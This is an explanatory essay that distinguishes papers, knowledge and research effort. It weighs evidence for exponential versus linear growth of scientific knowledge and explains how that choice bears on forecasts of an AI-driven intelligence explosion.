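# Does the growth of scientific literature measure the growth of knowledge, and what does the answer mean for forecasts of automated research?

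## Papers, knowledge and research effort as separate quantities

Scientific literature is the body of papers, books and patents in which researchers report their findings. Its modern form dates from the mid-seventeenth century, when the first journals appeared. In the mid-twentieth century, Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the statistical study of science, concluded that science grows exponentially and doubles in size every 10 to 15 years. Bornmann and Mutz (2014) note in *Growth rates of modern science* that this thesis has become generally accepted. But Price counted papers and the references in them, and scholars disagree about whether human knowledge has grown at the same pace. Kang and Fu (2024) hold in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* that "producing knowledge is far more challenging than producing papers".

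The disagreement matters in practice now that artificial intelligence (AI) does some of the work of research. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up discovery enormously, starting with discoveries about AI itself. Any such forecast relies on an assumption about how much progress a given amount of research produces, and much of the evidence for that assumption comes from the history of science. If counting papers gives a different picture of that history than counting findings, the forecast will also depend on which is counted.

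### Texts, knowledge and effort

Papers are the easiest of the three quantities to count, since databases record every one with its date, but a paper is not a fixed unit. For roughly the first hundred years of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, the editor printed letters that had been read aloud to members, and scientists did not submit papers in the modern sense. Today an author under pressure to publish can split one study into several articles, each reporting the smallest result that a journal will accept (the "least publishable unit"). Databases also widen their coverage. Bornmann and Mutz cite an analysis of the years 2000 to 2008 in which the number of articles in a leading database rose by 34 percent, while the growth of science itself accounted for a rise of only 17 percent.

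Knowledge is harder to measure than the number of papers. The knowledge stock is what people know at a given time, as distinct from the texts that report it. A survey article adds a text but may add no knowledge, and a refutation can show that something people took for knowledge was false. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress* (2002, revised 2024), Ilkka Niiniluoto explains that counts of publications and citations cannot define progress because they leave out what the papers say. A heavily cited paper has certainly influenced its field, but it may have misled it. To judge whether a work advances science, one has to compare its content with what the scientific community knew when it came out.

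Research effort is the labour and money that go into research. Governments measure it by the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The manual defines research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work "undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for it. Work qualifies because of its aim, and its outcome must be uncertain, so a laboratory whose experiments all fail adds as much to the statistics as one that spends the same amount and finds a cure. Statisticians record the money spent and the people employed, either as a headcount or in full-time equivalents. A lecturer who gives half her working time to research counts as one person in the headcount and half a person in full-time equivalents. The manual offers much less guidance on measuring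 results, which may take a long time to appear and may emerge elsewhere, through people who had no part in the research.

In practice, the three quantities are easily confused. Since 2008, the international rules for national accounts have treated R&D spending as investment in an asset, so a country can increase its recorded research capital by spending more, whatever the research produces. Economists commonly use patent counts to measure research output, but the counts can also serve as a proxy for research input. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) object to both uses because a change in patent law can alter the count without any change in the research.

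### Stock, flow and doubling time

A stock is the amount of something at one moment, and a flow is the amount that arrives over a period. All the papers in a library are a stock, and the papers it receives this year are a flow. Research effort is normally a flow, such as a year's spending, though one can add up past years to get a cumulative total. Confusing stocks with flows causes a good deal of trouble in this subject. For example, if the yearly addition to knowledge stops growing, knowledge itself still grows by the same amount each year.

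A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. The time a quantity takes to double, its doubling time, is constant under exponential growth, while under linear growth each doubling takes longer than the one before. A 2020 successor study, also titled *Growth rates of modern science*, found that publications worldwide grew by 4.1 percent a year over the long run. At that rate, the number of publications doubles in about 17 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a million.

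Suppose a field begins with 1,000 papers and 100 units of knowledge. Every 15 years, its total number of papers doubles and its knowledge grows by 50 units. These figures and the unit of knowledge are invented.

| Year | Total papers | Knowledge stock | Papers per unit of knowledge | New papers per new unit, previous 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | – |
| 15 | 2,000 | 150 | 13 | 20 |
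| 30 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 45 | 8,000 | 250 | 32 | 80 |
| 60 | 16,000 | 300 | 53 | 160 |

After 60 years the field has 16 times as many papers and three times as much knowledge. The number of papers per unit of knowledge has risen from 10 to 53. That average understates the change because it includes the early units, which took few papers each. Each new unit took 20 papers in the first period and 160 in the last. Knowledge took 30 years to double from 100 to 200 units, and at the same pace, doubling again to 400 will take 60 years.

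The last column does not by itself show that something is wrong with science, because the table omits research effort and the conclusion depends on the figures used for it. *Plea to publish less* (2022) compares exponential growth in papers with linear growth in ideas and raises the possibility that science has passed from "facts to pathology". It also allows that new fields or a growing number of scientists might account for the gap, which is the better interpretation.

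In the first case, the field employs 100 researchers throughout. Each writes 10 papers in the first period and 80 in the last, while the knowledge gained per researcher stays constant. Readers have far more to get through, which is a real burden, but a unit of discovery takes no more labour than before. In the second case, the workforce doubles every period, from 100 in the first to 800 in the fourth. Each researcher writes 10 papers in every period, and the knowledge gained per researcher falls to an eighth of its initial level. Total papers and total knowledge are the same in both cases. Research productivity, meaning progress per unit of effort, collapses only in the second, and even that need not be a sign of bad science, since researchers may have solved the easier problems first.

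Some of the extra papers may also be useful in ways that a count of new findings would miss, such as repeating an experiment to check it or describing a dataset for others to use. The number of papers also depends on much besides discovery. *The Memory of Science* (2016) attributes the size of the research workforce, its funding and its published output to technological and institutional factors. It also reports that the number of coauthors per paper in the natural sciences has grown by about 4 percent a year for half a century. This makes papers per researcher harder to interpret, because if every coauthor counts a joint paper as a whole one, a scientist's personal list can lengthen while the field publishes no more per head.

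In September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used the name "production-progress paradox" for a real-world version of the pattern, in which individual researchers become more productive while collective progress slows by most measures. He thinks AI makes it worse, because researchers who consult similar models will tend towards similar ideas. He argues that the paradox persists because output is visible at once while progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so institutions reward output.

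### The intelligence explosion

The most ambitious forecasts of automated research descend from an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which brought the argument to a wider public in the 1990s, also quotes Good's estimate that the machine would more probably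 than not be built within the twentieth century.

The date was wrong, but the reasoning does not depend on it. A more serious problem is that the argument contains no quantities. As Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good assumes that the step can repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. It can continue forever without an explosion. If each machine is 10 percent better than its predecessor, the eighth successor is more than twice as good as the original. If the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, halving each time, no successor is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first machine. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. The speed of progress also depends on how long each step takes, because if the steps get shorter, progress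 can become very fast even when each gain is modest.

Present-day versions of the argument do not require a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI systems that accelerate AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes the outcome as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The acceleration would come from a larger research workforce. Only thousands of people now do research at the frontier of AI, but software can be copied,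 so automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. As those systems help to build better successors, the effective workforce grows again.

### Why a forecast needs two measures

Going from thousands of researchers to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If progress were strictly proportional to effort, a year of such research would achieve what used to take a thousand years. But if each doubling of the workforce raised the pace by only 20 percent, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers, ten doublings would make progress about six times faster, which would still be remarkable. Deciding which figure is closer to the truth requires more than reasoning about intelligence. It requires records of past effort and progress in the same field, and an estimate of how progress has responded to effort.

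Both records are hard to come by. Erdil and colleagues, who set out several methods for making such estimates, warn that either measure may be the wrong one. To measure research effort on chess programs, for example, one could count the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow far faster because it starts from almost nobody. The computing power that researchers use for experiments may also matter, and a headcount misses it. Erdil and colleagues also quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, who wanted to include the falling price of artificial light in their study of research productivity but gave up. They had an excellent price series, but they could not construct a series of research effort that captured all the work that had pushed the price down, including work on electric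 generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes.

Progress is also hard to measure, as chess again shows. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate. Ord points out that an Elo rating is in essence the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, even when nobody disputes the results of the games. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the quantity in a model of an intelligence explosion should represent for intelligence in general.

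Companies' figures on automation are easily mistaken for figures on progress. According to the GovAI paper, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. This is a very rapid change in who does the work, but it doesn't show how much faster the work advances. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate indicators for the extent of automation (the number of human researchers, how computing power is used, the share of spending that goes to capital) and for the pace of AI progress. Narayanan also distinguishes automating tasks from making faster progress.

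Some direct evidence on pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained in one year what would earlier have taken two, as reported in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic withheld from publication the evidence that METR had found most useful. The estimate concerns scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These scores measure the kind of progress a forecast needs much better than the share of code that AI writes, which resembles a count of papers.

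### Where the views divide

Four questions separate those who expect research to accelerate from those who think it is slowing down. The first is whether newer papers change their fields less than older papers did. If they do, the literature can grow very rapidly while knowledge grows steadily. If they don't, the case for a slowdown has to rest on something other than the papers. The second question is whether to measure growth in absolute or percentage terms. In the table above, knowledge gains 50 units in every period, which is constant progress in absolute terms but a decline in percentage growth, from 50 percent in the first period to 20 percent in the last.

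The other two questions concern AI. The first is whether researchers who use AI, and can therefore write more papers, also discover more, which is an empirical question. The second is about research on AI itself, on which forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend. If each further improvement takes more effort than the last, a growing workforce of machines may only maintain the current pace. Progress speeds up if improvements add to that workforce faster than they become harder to find.

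## The view that knowledge grows exponentially with the literature

The simplest view is that knowledge grows as fast as the literature. Scientists publish what they find and others build on it, so if the literature doubles every 15 years or so, knowledge should grow at a similar rate. Price provided both the first good data for this view and its best explanation.

### Price's law of growth

In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) plotted the running total of abstracts printed since January 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. Between the world wars, the total followed an exponential curve very closely, doubling every ten or eleven years. He then examined a much narrower subject, the mathematics of determinants and matrices. Its literature started from what amounted to a single paper in 1760, doubled every 11.8 years until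 about 1880, and then grew linearly.

Price explained the difference by comparing research to exploration. Each discovery in unknown territory prompts others, so the pace rises with the amount already found, whereas consolidating familiar territory proceeds at a steady rate. A field can therefore fall back to linear growth once the research front has moved on, while science as a whole keeps growing exponentially because new fields keep opening.

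Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, estimated that the average paper receives about one citation a year and that a new paper needs about 12 citations. There is thus one new paper each year for every 12 existing ones, a growth rate of about 8 percent. Ten years after a paper is published, any given new paper is only half as likely to cite it, but there are twice as many new papers that might.

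The best part of the case is its explanation for exponential growth. If researchers use existing findings to make new ones, then the more findings there are, the more new ones they should produce. But Price's figures count papers and references, and the number of papers could keep growing at the same rate even if each one contained less that was new.

Price expected the growth of science to follow an S-shaped curve, climbing exponentially and then levelling off near a ceiling. By the time he wrote *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), science had grown by a factor of 100,000. Growing another hundredfold, he wrote, would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted on the website Today in Science History). A 1963 review in The New York Review of Books compared the S-shaped curve to the growth of a population of fruit flies in a bottle.

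Two years later he thought growth had begun to level off. Since about 1950, output in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen increasingly short of the old trend. He calculated that the shift from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, so growth in those countries would end between 1980 and 1995. He added that developing countries could keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

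### Measuring three and a half centuries

No database holds every paper since the seventeenth century, so Bornmann and Mutz, in *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), studied the early literature through later citations to it. They took 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a selective database, and counted their 755.6 million references by the year of the cited work, going back to 1650. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted a series of connected straight lines to the yearly counts on that scale and estimated from the data where each line should end.

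They found three phases of growth: under 1 percent a year until about 1750, 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and then 8 or 9 percent, depending on whether they used the references from all 33 years or only those from 2012. The counts drop after 2000 only because the newest papers had had little time to collect citations.

In the 2020 successor study, Bornmann, Mutz and Robin Haunschild counted publications directly, combining four databases: the Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions. Only Dimensions reaches back to the 1660s, and the Web of Science begins in 1900, so they treated the four as imperfect records of the same process and filled the gaps in the shorter series with statistical estimates. Their piecewise model gives each period its own growth rate. The average over the whole span is the 4.1 percent a year already mentioned, about half the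 rate estimated from references for most of the twentieth century.

| What they counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References, by year of the cited work | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 156 |
| | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 30 |
| | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 9 |
| Running total of publications | 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| | 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
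| | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14 |

The gap for the twentieth century exists mainly because papers age. The reference count omits papers that nobody cites any more, and older years have more of them. Suppose that output grows by 5 percent a year and that a paper loses 3 percent of its citations with each year of age. The number of references will then rise by about 8 percent from one year of publication to the next. The gap between 5 and 8 percent is close to the difference between the two studies, and Bornmann and Mutz themselves warned that ageing inflated their rate. Their count of 755.6 million references, about 20 for each citing paper, also includes a famous work every time someone cites it. The method measures how much attention recent scientists pay to each year's work, not how much scientists published that year.

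Ageing can't explain the earliest period, where the references give the lower rate. The successor study's rate is probably higher there because it tracks a running total, which grows quickly in percentage terms when it starts near zero, even if yearly output stays flat. If scientists had published exactly ten papers every year from 1665, the total would still have grown by an average of 2 percent a year between 1675 and 1809. The figure of 2.87 percent for that period is therefore weak evidence that science was speeding up. The rate since 1952 is much more reliable because the total was already large by then.

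Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz also tested Price's S-curve. For all publications together, it fitted worse than a single exponential, and a sequence of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either. Price forecast a slowdown in individual countries too early, since British publications were still growing by 6.4 percent a year after 1983. Recent figures look closer to his forecast. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report from the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, counts 2.19 million papers worldwide in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, growth of 4.9 percent a year. Yet the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan together published less than 2 percent more in 2024 than in 2014. China and India supplied about two-thirds of the world's increase, much as Price had expected of countries that came to science later.

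### Why papers might stand for knowledge

The view that knowledge grows with the literature assumes that each paper adds to what people know. The usual reason for thinking so is that findings enter the common stock through publication, since nobody else can check or use an unpublished result. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz quote, defined a scientific contribution as an offering that is accepted, "however provisionally, into the common fund of knowledge".

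Price, in *The Chicago lectures*, went further and defined science as whatever appears in the scientific literature. This excludes military secrets and Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks, and Price conceded that it was a little hard on Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century physicist and chemist who left much of his work unpublished. The definition is convenient for counting, but it doesn't help in judging whether knowledge grows as fast as papers, because it settles the question in advance. Merton's version is better because it requires acceptance by colleagues, which published work may not receive, but a count of papers doesn't record whether it did.

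Peer review goes some way towards filling that gap. Before a journal prints a paper, other experts judge whether it is valid, significant and original. Jisc (2026), the body that runs digital services for British universities, reports in a joint study with the publisher Elsevier that submissions are growing faster than publications and that acceptance rates are falling, which counts against the idea that journals have simply stopped rejecting papers. But reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish, and a count of papers gives one that is barely good enough the same weight as one that founds a field. Peer review also lets through some papers that should be rejected. NCSES cites research finding that the output of paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell places on the author list, doubles every year and a half, and papers written with AI put further strain on reviewers.

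Supporters also compare the growth of science to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson (2000) made this comparison and denied that scientists had become more verbose or were publishing merely to survive. As evidence, he said that the time he could go without reading the journals before falling behind on important research had shrunk from years to months over his career. Daruka (2014), in *Confined to Grow?*, also compared the growth of science to Moore's law after finding a 300-fold rise in yearly publications since 1900.

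The comparison with Moore's law shows that something that depends on knowledge can improve exponentially for decades. But it gives little support for measuring knowledge by counting papers, because the growth rates are so different. In the 15 years the literature takes to double, computing power at Moore's pace grows about a thousandfold. Tyson's test is more direct, but it depends on one reader's judgment of what was important, and a reader will also fall behind faster if the same discoveries are spread across more papers.

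### What the growth consists of

The most obvious reason for the growth in papers is growth in the number of scientists. Price took yearly output to be proportional to the number of people working in a field, and rough calculations for recent years supported this. *The Memory of Science* attributes annual growth of about 4 percent in papers largely to a research workforce that grew by 4 to 6 percent a year between 1997 and 2012. Jisc and Elsevier also find that investment and researcher numbers closely track the number of articles.

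In a 2016 study, Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière followed the careers of more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Scientists had come to publish more papers, but with more coauthors. After adjusting for shared authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that the individual publication rate had not risen overall and had mostly fallen.

This finding weakens one common objection to the exponential view. If pressure to publish were the main cause of the literature's growth, we would expect each scientist to be publishing more papers, and on this evidence they are not, though each paper may now contain less. But the same finding raises a bigger problem for the view. If the number of papers rises in step with the number of researchers, a count of papers largely measures research effort. A forecaster who used it to measure progress would be assuming that progress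 is proportional to effort.

Easier publishing may also have contributed to the growth in articles. *The Memory of Science* mentions word processors, online submission and open-access journals, which are free to read, though Jisc and Elsevier found no clear evidence that open access drives the growth.

Even the number of papers is uncertain. Jisc and Elsevier, using Scopus, put the total for 2025 at more than four million articles, eight times as many as half a century earlier, and give average growth of 5.1 percent a year. An eightfold rise over exactly 50 years is 4.2 percent a year compounded, so the two figures probably use different periods or averages. Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026), a company's analysis of the open database OpenAlex, reports 7.23 million articles for 2025, up 11.9 percent on 2024.

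Annual article counts from different databases can move in opposite directions. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Drop in number of scientific articles published worldwide* reports a fall from 3.06 million in 2021 to 2.77 million in 2023, while the NCSES count rose from 3.13 to 3.29 million. A constant error matters little in the long run, because a database that misses half of all papers every year is one doubling behind but shows the same growth rate. Coverage that keeps widening raises the measured growth rate, and according to NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026), both Scopus and the Web of Science have continued to widen theirs since 2016.

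Bornmann and Mutz, whose figures give the view much of its support, write that it is unclear whether growth in numbers is "directly related to an 'increase of actionable knowledge'". Their examples of such knowledge are knowledge that reduces people's needs or extends our understanding of nature in some lasting way. They repeated the caveat in the successor study.

Price himself came to doubt that important work grows as fast as the literature. In 1951 he gave every paper equal weight, assuming that the mix of important and minor work stayed the same over time. He also noticed that outstanding advances by individuals hardly affected the curve, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to measure discovery. By 1963 he held that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total. The New York Review of Books reported that he thought science as a whole doubled every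 10 to 15 years and very good work only every 20. In 1965 he estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would write half of the papers and probably 70 to 80 percent of the important content. If the total grew to a hundred million, that group would grow only to 10,000.

The square root of an exponential is still an exponential, with twice the doubling time. Price's rule therefore supports a weaker version of the view, in which important knowledge grows exponentially at about half the rate of the literature. That version is easier to defend, but it relies on an estimate of how importance is distributed among authors, and Price did not test that estimate against the content of their work.

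Price also suggested in 1965 that a raw count of papers or people might be like the physical strength of a sound, which must increase by a constant proportion for a listener to hear equal steps. The logarithm of the count, which grows linearly, would then be the better measure of a field's stature. He reckoned that science had grown almost a millionfold since Newton's time. Under the square-root rule, its important part had grown about a thousandfold, and on the logarithmic scale the whole of science had advanced by about 20 equal steps, one for each doubling.

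## The view that knowledge grows linearly while papers multiply

Price offered the logarithm as a fairer measure of a field's stature. Other scholars hold that knowledge itself grows roughly as the logarithm of the literature. Each doubling of the literature would then add about the same amount to what people know, so knowledge would grow linearly while papers grow exponentially. Kang and Fu trace doubts about exponential growth in knowledge to the biochemist and Nobel laureate Fritz Lipmann, who argued in 1962 that human minds are too limited and evolve too slowly to sustain it. Later researchers tried to settle the question by measurement.

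### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed a law of logarithmic returns in a 1978 book and took it up again in *Epistemetrics* (2006), his attempt to quantify knowledge. Information, for him, is whatever the literature contains. Knowledge, in a conception that Rescher takes from Kant, is information that forms a system. The law makes the amount of knowledge proportional to the logarithm of the amount of information:

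K = log I

Each additional unit of knowledge therefore requires multiplying the amount of information by a fixed factor. With logarithms to base 2, that factor is two, so a field gains one unit when it grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000, and the next when it reaches 4,000. Once it has a million papers, it must add a million more to gain one unit. If its literature doubles every 15 years, it gains one unit every 15 years.

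Rescher's law implies much slower growth than Price's rule. Suppose a field grows from 10,000 papers to a million. By Price's square-root rule, it has ten times as much important work, while by Rescher's law it has one and a half times as much knowledge. In *Quality Retardation*, a chapter of the same book, Rescher argues that the higher the quality of information, the more its growth slows as the total increases.

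Diminishing returns are plausible, since much new work repeats or refines what people already know. But they do not imply a logarithm. A cube root also gives diminishing returns, yet like Price's square root it would leave knowledge growing exponentially. Data are therefore needed to determine the exact function, and with it whether knowledge grows linearly or exponentially. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, published in *Scientometrics*, tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and confirmed it except in the early phases of the two disciplines, so the law is a poor guide to young fields.

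### Counting concepts in titles

One way to measure the range of ideas in a set of papers is to count the concepts in their titles. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, did this for 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, going back as far as 1886. She removed general words such as "study" and "method", treated the words between them as phrases, and kept at most the last three words of each phrase. She then counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases, each from about 3,000 articles, and called this count cognitive extent. The samples have to be the same size because a larger sample will contain more distinct phrases even if its subject matter is no wider.

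The number of papers published each year rose by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, while cognitive extent, the range of topics covered, grew roughly linearly and by a factor of only a few. In physics, the two sometimes moved quite differently. Output fell to a fifth of its earlier level during the Second World War, but the range of topics did not shrink. In the 1970s, output stood still while the range widened faster than at any other time. Papers by very large teams covered the narrowest range. In physics, a sample of papers with more than 100 authors covered only 35 percent of the range found in a sample of the same size from the whole field.

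The method is very sensitive to misfiled articles. Milojević traced an odd spike in astronomy for 1963 to 46 articles from *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that a database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*. The choice of journals made little difference in astronomy, where any one of the main journals gave a similar value, to within 5 percent. The physics data are less complete because they come only from American journals. Milojević gives this as the reason physics appears to have barely advanced in the first decades of the twentieth century, when most of the founders of relativity and quantum mechanics were publishing in Europe.

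A more basic difficulty with using these results against exponential growth is that a sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. Once a field reaches 5,000, its cognitive extent can double only once more, whatever its researchers discover. Linear growth is a fair description of the data, but sustained exponential growth was never possible on this measure. The count shows whether a typical batch of papers covers a wider range of concepts than it used to. Milojević does not equate the number of concepts with knowledge.

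In a later essay for the OECD, *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Milojević applied the method to the whole Web of Science from 1900 to 2020. Growth was again linear, and fastest from 1945 to 1951 and from 1958 to 1965, after the launch of Sputnik. From 2004 it slowed and in some years stopped. Physics, astronomy and biology kept widening, chemistry and engineering appeared to stagnate, and medicine had been contracting since about 2009. China published more papers than any other country in 2019, but they covered a narrower range than those of the United States, France or Germany.

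The essay describes cognitive extent as a static measure, with each value calculated only from one period's papers, so a flat line does not mean that knowledge has nearly stopped growing. Researchers can keep answering new questions for decades within the same range of topics. The essay also compares science to building a ladder, with cognitive extent as an indicator of how fast scientists add rungs. If that is right, a flat line means that knowledge grows steadily, and a rising straight line means that it grows roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but considerably faster than linear.

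Milojević's count also gives every phrase equal weight. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) criticises this and proposes weighting concepts by how new and informative they are. Equal weighting works if the mix of important and trivial phrases stays the same from decade to decade, because, as Milojević argued, the two average out in such large samples. There is evidence that the mix has changed. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, mapped the concepts in 2.6 million abstracts from the physical and social sciences, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same abstract. They distinguished a densely connected core of general concepts, such as "vaccination", from a periphery of specific ones, such as "diastolic blood pressure". In the physical sciences, the core's share of all concepts fell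 by more than a quarter between 1965 and 2016, and the core itself changed less from year to year. Growth in the number of phrases may therefore come increasingly from specialised terms.

### Counting encyclopedia articles

Encyclopedia editors filter the literature by writing only about subjects they think worth an entry. Zhang (2022), in *Growth Rates of Knowledge*, treated English Wikipedia articles as units of knowledge and tracked their number monthly from 2001 to January 2022. Growth was very fast until 2006, while editors could copy material from existing sources. After that, the number of new articles per month declined slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is time. The total therefore grows approximately as t/ln t, slightly slower than a straight line. An earlier study by Bongwon Suh and colleagues, which Kang and Fu cite, also found that Wikipedia's growth was slowing.

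Zhang's formula fitted the totals closely, with errors under 1 percent after 2010. But the result depends on what one counts. The number of categories editors use to sort the articles grew as t × ln t, a little faster than a straight line. Zhang also counted the scientific papers that Wikipedia cites, about 1.85 million by 2022, and found that editors had added them at a nearly steady rate too.

Wikipedia's growth is a weak measure of discovery. The site began in 2001 with several thousand years of knowledge to write up, so a new article may well describe something known since antiquity. Its growth also depends on volunteers' labour. Zhang reports that the number of editors followed much the same curve as the number of articles, just as the number of papers follows the number of scientists. If twice as many people had volunteered, Wikipedia would probably have grown faster without any change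 in what humanity knew.

### The knowledge quantification index

In the largest study supporting linear growth, Kang and Fu analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, linked by 1.76 billion citations, and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. Their measure, the knowledge quantification index (KQI), uses only the pattern of citations. It treats a paper's references as its justification and later citations as a sign that others accept it, in line with the philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

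The index is a difference between two entropies. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that it takes to pick out one item from a set. Structural entropy is the average number once the items belong to nested groups. Items in the same group can share part of their code, as neighbouring addresses share part of a postcode. Fu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount*, an early account of the index, give an example with four objects. Without structure it takes two bits to identify one of them. With structure it takes 1.5 bits on average, and the half bit saved is the knowledge. In symbols, with H¹ for Shannon entropy and Hᵀ for structural entropy:

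K = H¹ − Hᵀ

In practice the group computes a score for each paper and adds the scores up. The score of a paper *a* is the sum, over every paper *b* in its reference list, of

V(a) / (d × W) × log₂( d × V(b) / V(a) )

Here d is the number of references in *a*, and W is the number of citations in the whole network. V is a paper's volume, which is the number of papers that cite it plus a share of the volume of each of those papers. A paper with ten references passes a tenth of its volume to each of them. A paper scores highly if a lot of later work descends from it and it builds on papers from which even more work descends.

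Suppose a network has 1,000 citations and a paper with a volume of 100 cites two others, each with a volume of 200. Its score is 0.2 bits. If it had cited four such papers, with everything else the same, its score would have been 0.3 bits. A paper that nobody cites has no volume and scores zero. The score does not depend on what a paper says. Fu and colleagues accept this and write that the value of knowledge depends more on its position than on its content. The index is therefore open to the objection Niiniluoto raises against counting publications and citations.

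Kang and Fu built a network for each year and calculated its KQI, starting in 1920 for papers and 1990 for patents because earlier citations were too sparse. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the first 70 percent of each series and used both to predict the rest. The straight line was more accurate for papers and for patents, although the number of patents had grown much more slowly than the number of papers. They found the same pattern in 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects.

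They tested only a line and an exponential, however. The line fit better, but another curve may fit better still. In Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024), the network scientist Xiangyi Meng, who was not involved in the study, called the linear result surprising and thought a polynomial close to a line was more likely.

In most individual fields, knowledge grows along several straight lines in succession. Kang and Fu identified the inflection points, where the slope changes, with a statistical procedure that adds one only when the data strongly favour it. Physics has three, around 1954, 1976 and 2004. Inflection points were more likely when a field had recently produced a paper with a very high disruption index, a score for how far later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. Kang and Fu conclude that people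 have mistaken the rapid growth around a breakthrough for a general explosion of knowledge.

Some breaks fit that account better than others. Pattern recognition has a break in 2013 and natural language processing has one at the end of 2014, just as deep learning was transforming both fields. But the last break in machine learning was in 1978, and the last in artificial intelligence was in 1976. A series of straight lines can also approximate almost any smooth curve. If a field's slope steepens at each break, its growth is accelerating even though each segment is linear.

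Kang and Fu also found that 9.27 percent of the papers, about 20 million, hold 90.73 percent of the total KQI. This cutoff is the point where the two shares add up to 100 percent. In its 2021 account, which covered 185 million papers published since 1970, the group put the shares at 13.92 and 86.08 percent.

This concentration is partly built into the index, which scores papers without citations at zero. Scientists also could not have skipped the other 194 million papers and kept nine-tenths of the knowledge. The top papers get their scores from later work that builds on them, and without that work they would lose most of their volume. Fu and colleagues warn against treating low-scoring papers as worthless, since the whole structure depends on them.

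Kang and Fu infer from the gap between the two curves that scientific productivity may be falling. They mean the knowledge gained per paper, not research productivity. Meng doubts that the number of articles is a reliable denominator, given how much articles vary in quality, and suggests looking at research funding.

### Linear growth in random networks

The choice of entropy as a measure partly explains a straight line. The Shannon entropy of a set of N equally weighted items is log₂ N, so a literature of a million papers has an entropy of about 20 bits, and one of two million has about 21. If the literature doubles every 15 years, it gains one bit every 15 years, regardless of what the new papers contain. KQI is a difference between two entropies, not a simple logarithm, so this example does not prove that KQI behaves the same way.

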